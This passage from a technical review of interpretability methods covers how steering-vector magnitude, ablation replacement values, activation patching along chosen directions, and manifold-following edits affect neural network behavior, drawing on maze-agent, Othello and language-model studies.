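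With the redrawn scenes, a researcher could test this directly by replacing the whole hidden state with the one from an image in which only the block has moved, then comparing the network's later predictions with the simulator's. If they match, the network can use a state with the block moved alone, and the edits failed because of how they constructed that state. If they don't, retraining the network on images with independently chosen arm and block positions, as Kabeli proposes, would show whether the training data was the cause.

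## Steering vectors that are too large

Even when a steering vector points the right way, a researcher has to add enough of it to change the network's behavior but not so much that the network malfunctions. Most of the evidence on magnitude comes from steering language models toward traits such as joy or honesty.

### Length and angle

If an activation has length 100 and a researcher adds a perpendicular steering vector of the same length, the result has length √(100² + 100²), or about 141, and points 45 degrees away from the original. A longer steering vector turns the activation further, but never past the vector's own direction.

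| Length of the added vector | New length | Turn | Original content after rescaling to length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 103 | 14° | 97% |
| 50 | 112 | 27° | 89% |
| 100 | 141 | 45° | 71% |
| 200 | 224 | 63° | 45% |
| 500 | 510 | 79° | 20% |

The last column matters because transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale an activation to a standard size before the next computation uses it, in some cases after subtracting the average value. Rescaling keeps the activation's direction but shrinks every part of it by the same factor. In the example, the content that the edit was not meant to change shrinks to 71% of its original size.

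In most transformers, the extra length persists because each later layer normalizes only a copy of the activation, then adds its output to the original. These outputs are limited in size because they are computed from normalized inputs, so the longer the activation is, the less each addition can change its direction.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that if a researcher adds the same vector at every position in the text, the model's output comes to depend only on the vector and not on the prompt as the magnitude grows without limit. When they steered toward joy at a very large magnitude, the most probable next words included "happiness" and "laughter". They also tested eleven language models on ordinary text, and the prediction error rose at first and then leveled off, as the proof implies. For small magnitudes, they show in a simplified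 model that the added error grows with the square of the magnitude, so doubling a small edit roughly quadruples the added error.

The same steering coefficient can affect activations differently depending on their length. A vector of length 100 turns a perpendicular activation of length 50 by 63 degrees, but one of length 400 by only 14 degrees. Activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, which is why *Angular Steering* (2025) recommends rotating them instead of adding a vector. Length also varies within a layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that the first token of a prompt has an unusual length in Llama and Qwen models, and that lengths vary much more in Gemma than in either.

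### Where the effect peaks

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures. Its coefficients multiplied mean-difference vectors by 1 to 20, so even the weakest edit added the full average difference that occurs naturally.

A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. As the steering coefficient increased, most of the intended behaviors became stronger, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient and then declined. A few, mostly involving formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with a prompt that asked for the behavior. Relevance was 44.0 with steering,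 compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

It is less clear which behaviors tolerate the most steering. Bas and Novak report that the peak in the sweep was lower for personality traits than for personas such as pirates, which is hard to reconcile with their average scores of 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for personas.

Steering can also damage a model's ability to answer questions. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool that turns a description of a behavior into changes to sparse-autoencoder features. They used it for 14 behaviors on 171 multiple-choice questions and compared it with asking for each behavior in the prompt.

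| | Llama-8B, prompted | Llama-8B, steered | Llama-70B, prompted | Llama-70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behavior (0–5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Correct answers | 66.2% | 46.3% | 86.9% | 73.4% |

This experiment compares methods without varying the magnitude, so it can't show the magnitude at which damage begins. Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.302 for Llama-8B and 0.307 for Llama-70B, so coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, which counted responses without a properly marked answer as wrong, and those responses were often incoherent. A researcher who checks only whether steered text reads well could therefore miss a loss of ability.

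### Making doses comparable

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B toward refusing requests, using 100 sparse-autoencoder features per layer and testing the same coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at several layers. For each feature, they recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Among features that reached this threshold, the median smallest coefficient was 3 at both layer 20 and layer 22, but the share of features that never reached it rose from 12% at layer 20 to 27% at layer 22.

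At layer 24 (92% of the way through the network), steering produced degenerate text across most of the coefficient range, and the researchers excluded this layer from their main analysis. They attribute the degenerate text to longer activations. The typical length was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, so by their account the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force.

That explanation is incomplete. If the edit grew in proportion to the activation, as the figure of 2.5 implies, it would have turned activations by about the same angle at both layers. If the added vector had a fixed length, which would fit the lack of scaling in the paper's formula, it would have turned the longer activations at layer 24 less. Either way, the edit was no larger relative to the activation at layer 24, so something else probably contributed. One possibility is that few layers remain after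 layer 24 to correct a disturbance.

The scoring also became less reliable at high magnitudes. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, and this method agreed with an independent judge on only 60% of responses at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20. So a falling curve may partly reflect scoring errors on broken text.

Steering magnitudes are easier to compare when researchers measure them against differences that occur naturally in the model's activations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) set the length of their vector to the average gap between honest and dishonest responses along the steering direction, so a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by that gap. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to be dishonest, then tried to restore its honesty by steering.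 The best results came at around layer 26 of 80, with honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100 and coherence of about 87 to 89. Coherence was high partly because they chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an honestly prompted model.

Even with this scaling, adding the vector to every token lowered scores on three tests of general ability at the chosen settings, and the scores collapsed at higher ones. Steering toward compassion also sharply reduced coherence beyond layer 30 at high coefficients. A natural-sized step can still overshoot if the activation is already where the researcher wants it, as when researchers added the cheese vector in a maze that already had cheese. Herbster and colleagues did less damage with a method that leaves a token alone if its activation is already on the honest side, and otherwise moves it further the more dishonest it looks.

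Aparin and Gaintseva controlled the angle instead, rotating each activation in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters until its cosine similarity with the steering direction reached a target between 0.1 and 0.7. For an activation that starts out perpendicular to the steering direction, a target of 0.7 requires a turn of almost exactly 45 degrees, as in the example. Probes given only an activation's direction detected the concepts about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance.

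Length still affected the damage. At the highest target, stretching the rotated activation to 1.2 times its original length cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. The strength of the intended effect changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested. The best length may be greater than 1.2, which was the largest tested. But restoring the original length after adding one fixed vector to every token made little difference, so preserving an activation's length doesn't reliably keep an edit safe.

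### The "validity decay" model

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equation for how a model's behavior changes across the full range of steering strengths. Each prompt is paired with two prewritten answers, such as a favorable and an unfavorable restaurant review. "Preference" is the log of the ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to them. "Utility" is log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the sum of the two probabilities. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still do the task, whichever opinion it expresses.

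The model rests on two assumptions. The first is that activations from inputs the network handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. The second is that later layers decode an activation less reliably the farther it is from this manifold, that larger edits move activations farther away on average, and that this explains most of the lost ability. For a positive steering coefficient *m*, the remaining validity is

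D(*m*) = (1 + (*m* − *m*₊)²/L)^(−p)

Here *m*₊ is the point where the line of steered activations is supposed to meet the manifold, L sets how far validity extends from that point, and p sets how quickly it decays. Negative coefficients have their own three values. The two measured quantities are then

preference = (α*m* + β)D(*m*) + b

utility = β′D′(*m*) + b′

The term α*m* is the push toward the intended answer, and D weakens its effect. For example, let *m*₊ = 0, L = 4, p = 1 and α = 1, and set β and b to zero. At *m* = 1, 2, 4 and 6, validity is 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying each value by *m* gives preferences of 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the effect peaks at *m* = 2 and then declines even though the push keeps growing.

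Xu and colleagues tested the equations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B. R², the share of variation that a curve explains, was above 0.95 in most settings. It was lower when they fitted the curves to training examples and applied them to test examples. The average R² for the preference curves of steering vectors then ranged from 0.53 to 0.88, and in one case R² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the mean every time. The averages for utility were higher, from 0.78 to 0.99.

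A close fit is weak evidence for the manifold explanation because the equation is flexible. With p = ½, preference in the example levels off instead of falling, and with a smaller p it keeps rising. The equation also has separate validity terms for preference and utility. Fitting both curves with a single shared term would be a stricter test, because one term should be enough if distance from one manifold caused both declines.

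Xu and colleagues assume the distance from the manifold rather than measuring it, and they infer *m*₊, L and p entirely from the model's outputs. Their results also suggest that D measures how well the network does the task rather than how natural its activations are. Unedited activations are natural, so validity should be highest at *m* = 0. But small edits sometimes increased utility, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the unedited activation may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold".

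### Three explanations for the decline

Leaving the manifold is only one possible reason why strong steering does harm. The vector may instead crowd out or overwrite information the network needs, or move the activation to a natural state that is wrong for the task. For example, a model whose activation matches the middle of a joyful story might well continue the story and ignore a question about algebra.

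The evidence for the first explanation is mostly indirect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) reason in the opposite direction from Xu and colleagues. Because their steering barely changed scores on a 100-question test, they conclude that it did not push activations out of distribution. But an edit can leave the natural distribution without changing the output, as changes in the behavioral null-space do. Both studies assume the point in question, that performance reveals distance from the manifold.

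Some crowding is unavoidable when normalization follows a large edit, as the table above shows. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly suggest, to explain their result on length, that a longer activation has more capacity, so it can express the concept without compressing everything else. This explanation doesn't fit their edit well, because the edit stretches the concept and everything else by the same factor, and a normalization layer would undo the stretch before the next computation. A more likely reason is that a longer activation changes less when later layers add to it, which would help if those layers respond badly to the edit.

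A steering vector can also redirect the model's attention away from the tokens it was focusing on. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a method that removes the part of the vector that does this. That part accounts for only a small fraction of the vector's length, and steering keeps over 95% of its effect without it. Removing it can therefore largely avoid any harm from misdirected attention without making the vector much shorter.

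The third explanation fits the loss of relevance that Bas and Novak observed, and the words about happiness that dominate under extreme steering toward joy. It fits the loss of coherence less well, since most natural text is coherent. The utility measure of Xu and colleagues doesn't separate the two losses, because it counts every answer other than the two prewritten ones as a failure, whether that answer is gibberish or fluent text on the wrong subject.

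Two comparisons could separate these explanations. The first uses a random vector with the same length and the same angle to the activation, which would shrink the original content just as much after normalization. If crowding is the main cause, the random vector should do about as much damage as the steering vector. To test for an unwanted natural state, a researcher could find real inputs whose activations lie equally far along the steering direction and ask the model the same unrelated questions in those contexts. If it does just as badly, the edit may have reproduced an ordinary state. If no real input produces an activation that far along the direction, the edit's magnitude is outside the natural range.

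To test whether large steering vectors hurt performance by pushing activations off the manifold, a researcher would have to measure the distance from the manifold at each steering magnitude. The researcher would then have to reduce that distance without weakening the edit along the steering direction, for example by following the curve of natural activations. If performance recovers, leaving the manifold was probably part of the problem, though the curved path may also preserve information that the straight one overwrote.

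### Sweeping the magnitude of a belief

The location of the cheese in a maze doesn't vary by degree the way the joyfulness of a text does, so doubling the signal for "cheese in the corner" doesn't correspond to a different maze. If a network pursues the cheese, we would expect its behavior to switch once the signal for the new location outweighs the signal for the old one, stay much the same over a range of magnitudes, and break down when the edit becomes too large. Near the switching point, the activation may encode two locations, so hesitation there is weak evidence about the network's goal.

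If the mouse takes sensible routes to the new location over a wide range of magnitudes, later layers are probably using that location. Success at a single magnitude is weaker evidence, because a researcher who tries enough values may find one that produces the expected moves by chance. This is unlikely to explain the +5.5 edit to the maze agent, which worked in many mazes besides the one used to tune it.

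The location of the stable range also matters. Suppose real cheese produces a value of 3 in some channel, but the mouse responds to an edit only at 15. The edit may then work through a hidden pathway, or it may be overpowering other channels that still encode the old location. If the edit worked at around 3, that would suggest that the network uses the edited value as it would a natural one.

Failure at every magnitude doesn't show that the goal is absent. The vector may point the wrong way, or the researcher may have edited the wrong layer. More broadly, Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. Their model scored 51.4 at impersonating public figures when steered, compared with 89.1 when prompted. Their result is only indirect evidence about beliefs, because impersonation requires many facts and a manner of speaking at once. Edits to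 single facts, such as the color of an Othello disc, have often worked.

Researchers can also bias a sweep by choosing the magnitude that best produces the behavior they predicted. It is better to fix the magnitude beforehand, for example at the natural distance between activations for the old and new locations. They can then check that the network still handles tasks unrelated to the supposed goal, such as avoiding walls, before looking where the mouse goes.

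## Taking replacement values from real runs

A researcher who adds a steering vector has to choose how much of it to add. Patching copies values from another run, which sets their size, but the copied values may not fit the rest of the activation.

### Zero, noise, mean and resampled values

Replacement values come from four main sources. Researchers mostly use the first three to remove information (ablation), but they can also use copied values to write in a new world state.

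| Replacement | How to compute it | What it removes | How natural it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Set the activation to zero | Everything this part of the network contributed | Natural only if the part is sometimes silent |
| Noise | Add random numbers, often to the vectors that represent the input words | Detail, more of it as the noise grows | Usually unlike any real activation |
| Mean | Average the activation over many inputs | Whatever distinguishes this input from the average | Each number is within its usual range, but perhaps no input produces the combination |
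| Resampled | Copy the activation from a run on another input | This input's information, which the other input's replaces | Natural on its own, but it may not fit its surroundings |

Attention heads are parts of a transformer that move information between words. To compare zeros with means as replacement values, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a fixed average and a remainder that depends on the input. Replacing the output with its mean removes only the remainder, while replacing it with zeros also removes the average. If later layers rely on the average always being there, zeros can do damage unrelated to the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

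The choice between zeros and means doesn't always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the outputs of the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of school math problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a smaller difference than the variation between samples of questions. But in preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean replacement often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

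Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation for such differences. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of its preference for the correct verdict. Suppose such a neuron has the value *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, with midpoint *m*. Replacing the value with *v* then gives a "dose" of

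λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/(*a*′ − *a*)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

For example, suppose the neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, which pushes the signal past the value for "false" instead of erasing it. If the average over all statements is 4, mean replacement gives a dose of 0, as intended. But for another pair with values of 5.2 and 4.8, the same average gives a dose of −5 because the two values are so close. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean replacement produced doses of up to 5.1 in size. Resampling from an equal mix of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or −1 at random, so about half the replacements change almost nothing and the other half reverse the signal.

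Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions in later parts of the models. For 68 of them, the effect on the verdict was roughly linear in the dose between −1 and 1 and leveled off below −1. Two studies of the same neuron could therefore disagree just because their replacement values amounted to different doses.

Damage may also come from the size of a change rather than from the information it removes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers. They replaced the output of one block of the network with its mean, then made a second change of exactly the same length in the same place, but with its numbers shuffled among the block's channels. In the smallest MambaVision model, mean replacement lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly as much.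 In another network, DeiT-Small, mean replacement lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffling did, so the comparison can detect lost information. The same control would suit the maze agent, because if shuffling an edit among the channels confuses the mouse just as much, we can learn little about the cheese from its confusion.

### Noise or a matched word

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is an early systematic comparison of noise with values from real inputs. Zhang and Nanda studied a three-step method for finding where a language model processes a fact. The researcher first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, so the model no longer answers "Paris". The third run uses the corrupted prompt but restores one part's activation from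 the first run. If the model answers "Paris" again, that part matters to the answer.

Researchers can corrupt the prompt by adding strong random noise to the vectors that represent its subject, or by replacing the subject with a similar one of the same length, such as "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect of restoring the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with matched words. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, matched replacement gave the sharper result.

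Zhang and Nanda studied what noise does inside a model using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy whichever name they attend to. On ordinary sentences, these heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", the heads still attended mainly to the correct name, which was now "John". With noise, they divided their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

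The researchers then restored the earlier heads that normally direct this attention. This brought back the model's whole preference for the correct name with matched replacement (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it with noise (0.49). Noise seems to have disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend matched replacement whenever a suitable word exists.

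Even with matched words, however, the third run still combines activations from two different sentences.

### When real values don't fit together

The proof about patching single coordinates implies that copied values can conflict with the activations around them, for example by representing cheese where the original maze has a wall. Copied values can also conflict with each other, for example when each of the eleven resampled cheese channels comes from a different maze.

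The first remedy is to use a donor run that matches the original in everything except the property to be changed. In the maze, only the cheese's location would differ. The researcher has to create a new donor state whenever the mouse moves, which at least doubles the computation. Matching also leaves less usable data. Ahmad and colleagues started with 1,208 facts, but their main tests used 478 to 598 pairs per model because they kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly.

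There may be no real run that differs from the original only in the edited feature. In Othello, flipping one disc can give a board that another legal game reaches, but that game must contain different moves. Its activations may therefore differ in what they record about the earlier moves as well as about the disc's color.

A second remedy is to copy every redundant code together. In the models where Ahmad and colleagues found two important neurons, changing both affected later parts of the model more than changing either one, because an unchanged neuron still carried the original signal. At small doses, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. Kousar and Zia similarly found, on a larger scale, that removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times the summed damage from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded far less.

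But someone has to find all the copies first. Copying more of a layer also makes the result less specific. If later layers receive information about the input only through that layer, copying all of it reproduces the rest of the donor run. This helps check what the network does when the state is fully natural, but it can't show which values guide the behavior. If a full copy sends the mouse to the new location and copying only the known cheese channels doesn't, the failure of the smaller edit isn't evidence against the network having a goal.

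The third remedy is to choose a target state that the environment allows, so that a real run can supply the replacement values. This excludes impossible states, and it can take work to find out which states are possible, as in Brodjian and colleagues' search for legal Othello games. The restriction matters less for many questions about goals, because a possible state unseen in training, such as cheese in the bottom-left corner, is often enough to distinguish between two candidate goals.

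### A patch that works through a dormant direction

Researchers often don't want to copy a whole layer or even a whole channel. If a property lies along one direction in the activation, they can copy only the part along that direction. With *h* the original activation, *s* the donor's and *v* a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

*h*′ = *h* + ((*s* − *h*)·*v*)*v*

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that such a patch can succeed through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has one input *x*, three hidden units and one output. The hidden values are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns its input. The first unit changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes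 the input to the output.

We can patch either the third unit or the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no edit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5, no edit | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Third unit copied | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch along the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

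The donor differs from the original by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference along the second patch's direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patch raises the second unit from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output. The change in the first unit, which the output ignores, determines how far the second unit moves. The patch gives exactly the expected answer, although it doesn't change the third unit, which carries the signal.

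Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, again using sentences about two names. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name came first, then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name was removed by patching along it. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average. They then removed the part of the direction that has little or no effect on the model's next step and repeated the patch. Finally, they copied the whole activation.

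| Location in layer 8 | Direction found by DAS | Ignored part removed | Whole activation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward block processes each word position separately, and the residual stream is the running total to which every block adds its output. In the feed-forward block, the patch lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and copying everything slightly strengthened the preference it should have weakened. Both results would be expected if the successful patch used a dormant direction. In the residual stream, all three edits worked. DAS could also find an effective direction in the feed-forward block when the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers, so its success there doesn't require anything the block had learned.

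In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They agree that patches of this kind will be common, but think they reflect how networks represent information. Real activations vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a useful direction may well include some of that variation.

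Their reworking of the small example is less convincing. They take the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), and remove the part that doesn't affect the output. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, and they conclude that the test would reject even a direction that everyone accepts. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and this remainder is shorter. When it is rescaled to length 1, the patched hidden values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes the test. The dormant direction also passes, because its remainder points the same way. The test can't distinguish the two directions when there is only one output, so the example doesn't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the feed-forward block has 768 outputs.

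In the small example, copying the third unit also produces an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5), since the first and third units are always equal in real runs. Both sides recognize this limit of the example in some form. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the good and dormant directions, but they argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

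Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. The original preference was about 33 to 1 in favor of the correct name, and the patch removed 46.7% of it on a logarithmic scale, leaving about 6.5 to 1. This is a substantial effect, but usually not enough to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that models often spread a signal over several components and that three patches of this strength would change the answer.

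Wu and colleagues' experiments give some support to that reply. When they trained DAS on one attention head at a time in the layer where the name information appears, no single head could switch the answer. Even the two most important heads together switched it less than 20% of the time. A low rate for one component therefore doesn't show that the component has no role.

Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to change one fact into another, such as the Eiffel Tower's location into the Colosseum's, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only reproduce the donor's answer. Testing it on new facts would show whether it encodes anything more general.

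The GPT-2 results suggest a simple check for this effect by copying the whole component as well as the chosen direction. If copying the direction works and copying the whole component doesn't, the direction patch probably doesn't act through the network's usual mechanism.

### Training edits to resemble real activations

DAS can select a dormant direction because its training rewards only the expected output. Grant and colleagues add a second objective, the counterfactual latent loss, which rewards edits for resembling natural activations. "Latent" means an internal activation, and "counterfactual" refers to the state the edit is meant to create.

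To compute this loss, the researcher first works out what the edited activation should represent. If the edit moves the cheese and leaves the mouse alone, for example, that would be the new cheese location with the mouse's original one. The researcher then collects natural activations from runs in which all these properties have the required values and averages them to get a target, *h*_CL. The loss compares the edited activation *ĥ* with this target:

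L_CL = ½‖*ĥ* − *h*_CL‖² − ½ cos(*ĥ*, *h*_CL)

The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. If the edited activation is (3, 4) and the target is (4, 3), the squared distance is 2 and the cosine similarity is 0.96, so the loss is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. A perfect match gives the minimum of −0.5.

Finally, training adds the two objectives together:

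L_total = εL_CL + L_DAS

The weight ε determines how much resemblance counts compared with the expected output. The network stays fixed, and training changes only the axes along which DAS copies values. Grant and colleagues tried this with Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model. When ε was small, the edited activations moved closer to natural ones, and the edits still produced the expected answer about as often.

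They also tested a modified version of the loss that compares only the parts of the activation that hold the chosen properties. The test used artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. The meaningful coordinates formed a two-by-five grid of points, one for each of ten classes, and a small network learned to name the class. Training DAS on outputs alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 between edited and natural activations along the meaningful coordinates. Training it on the modified loss alone reduced this distance more than fourfold, to 0.007, while accuracy stayed about the same (99.7% and 99.9%). These results included classes that DAS had not seen in training.

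In a harder test, the researchers divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, then trained DAS on one group and tested it on the other. The modified loss again outperformed the output objective. Across 30 training runs, a smaller distance in training was associated with higher accuracy on the unfamiliar group, and distance explained about 73% of the variation in accuracy. The gain was small, since reducing the distance by 0.025 corresponds to less than one percentage point of accuracy at the fitted slope. The runs also used three different training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of the relationship.

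The modified loss has been tried only in these simple artificial settings, and neither version of the loss guarantees a natural mechanism. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it. The target can also be unnatural, since an average of real activations may not match any real input. The modified loss partly avoids this problem by considering only the chosen properties, but it can therefore miss a contradiction between those properties and the rest of the activation.

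The loss also needs natural examples of the target state. In the language-model experiment, the existing data contained few of these, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a new input for each edit. Generating one would be easy for cheese in the bottom-left corner, because a researcher can draw the maze and run the network on it. But no real run supplies a target for an impossible state, such as an Othello board that no legal game reaches. A researcher could assemble a target from many games, taking each square's color from a game in which it occurs, but that assumes the network stores each square separately.

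## Learning the shape of natural activations and editing along it

The counterfactual latent loss pulls an edit toward an average of natural activations, which may itself be unnatural. Other methods first learn which activations a network normally produces, then use this to shape the edit. Some fit a curve or surface to natural activations and move along it, while others make an ordinary edit and then correct the result. *MANCE* (2026), which removes concepts from activations, states the shared assumption as a testable hypothesis that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay on the manifold should preserve other concepts better.

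In practice, staying on the manifold means staying close to the region that real inputs produce, not matching a real activation exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability one, adding a random steering vector gives an activation that no prompt would produce. This is less serious than it sounds, because prompts form a countable set while activations vary continuously, so almost any displacement, however small, misses every real activation.

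### A curve through the days of the week

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Other questions asked for months, letters or ages. All of these answers have a known order, which the researchers used to fit a curve:

1. They ran the model on every question and recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt, in layer 28. They kept the 64 directions in which these activations varied most.
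2. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gave one point per day.
3. They drew a smooth curve through these points in order. For days and months the curve closes into a loop, and for letters and ages it stays open.

The curve gives an activation *s*(*u*) for every position *u* along it. To get from Tuesday to Friday, a researcher can take a straight line between the two average activations, *h*₀ and *h*₁, or move along the curve between their positions, *u*₀ and *u*₁:

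straight line: *h*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t* *h*₁

curve: *h*(*t*) = *s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *t* *u*₁)

In both cases *t* runs from 0 to 1. Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each path, wrote each one into 16 prompts, and recorded the model's answer probabilities.

The most probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't adjacent along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any single day. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between two neighboring days would be 90% of the radius from the center. The midpoint between days three apart would be only 22% of the radius from the center, inside the loop where no prompt produces an activation.

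Both paths end at the average activation for the target day, so the choice between them affects only the intermediate points. A researcher who moves the cheese all the way to a new square gains little from a curved path if an activation for that square is available. The curve is more useful for partial edits and for states that nobody sampled.

### The naturalness score

To score the outputs, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's average answer probabilities for each day. For each edited output *p*, they found the nearest output *q* on this curve and computed

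d(*p*, *q*) = −log Σᵢ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ)

The distance is zero if the two outputs are identical. Suppose an edit puts half the probability on Monday and half on Thursday, while the nearest natural output puts all of it on Monday. The sum is then √0.5, or about 0.71, and the distance is about 0.35. A path's score is the sum of the distances at its 50 points, so a lower score means a more natural path.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
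|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight line's score was 2.8 times as high on average. But for weekdays, even a score of 0.93 is equivalent to fewer than three of the 50 points being as unnatural as the one in the example.

This score uses the nearest point anywhere on the curve, so it can't show whether an edit had the intended effect. An edit that left the answer at Monday throughout would score close to zero. The orderly sequence of days is the evidence that the edits changed the answer as intended.

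Another difference is that the straight-line edit replaced the whole activation, while the curved edit replaced only the part along the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest from the original prompt. This can't explain the results for weekdays and letters, because those tasks had only 49 and 48 prompts, which can differ from one another in at most 48 and 47 directions, so the 64 directions covered all the variation. It may have contributed to the result for ages, which had 909 prompts.

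Wurgaft and colleagues then worked backward, choosing a path of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activation paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with R² between 0.47 and 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42. So natural outputs seem to come mostly from activations near the curve. But for three of the four tasks, they added a small penalty to keep the search away from unusually long activations. If the search tends to drift toward them, some unnatural activations probably produce natural outputs too.

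In all of these tasks the edited concept is also the answer, and layer 28 is near the model's output. The location of the cheese is an intermediate quantity, which the network has to combine with the walls and the mouse's position before choosing a move. Wurgaft and colleagues leave edits to such quantities for future work.

### Moving across a grid and up a hill

A fitted surface can also represent a location. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5×5 grid and gave the model a long list of the words visited on a random walk through the grid. The model learned from this list to predict words on neighboring squares. Its average activations for the 25 squares formed a curved sheet, and the researchers fitted a surface to it. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did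 the reverse. Straight-line edits again caused jumps. This arrangement of words was new to the model, but the researchers could fit the surface because they had real inputs that described the arrangement.

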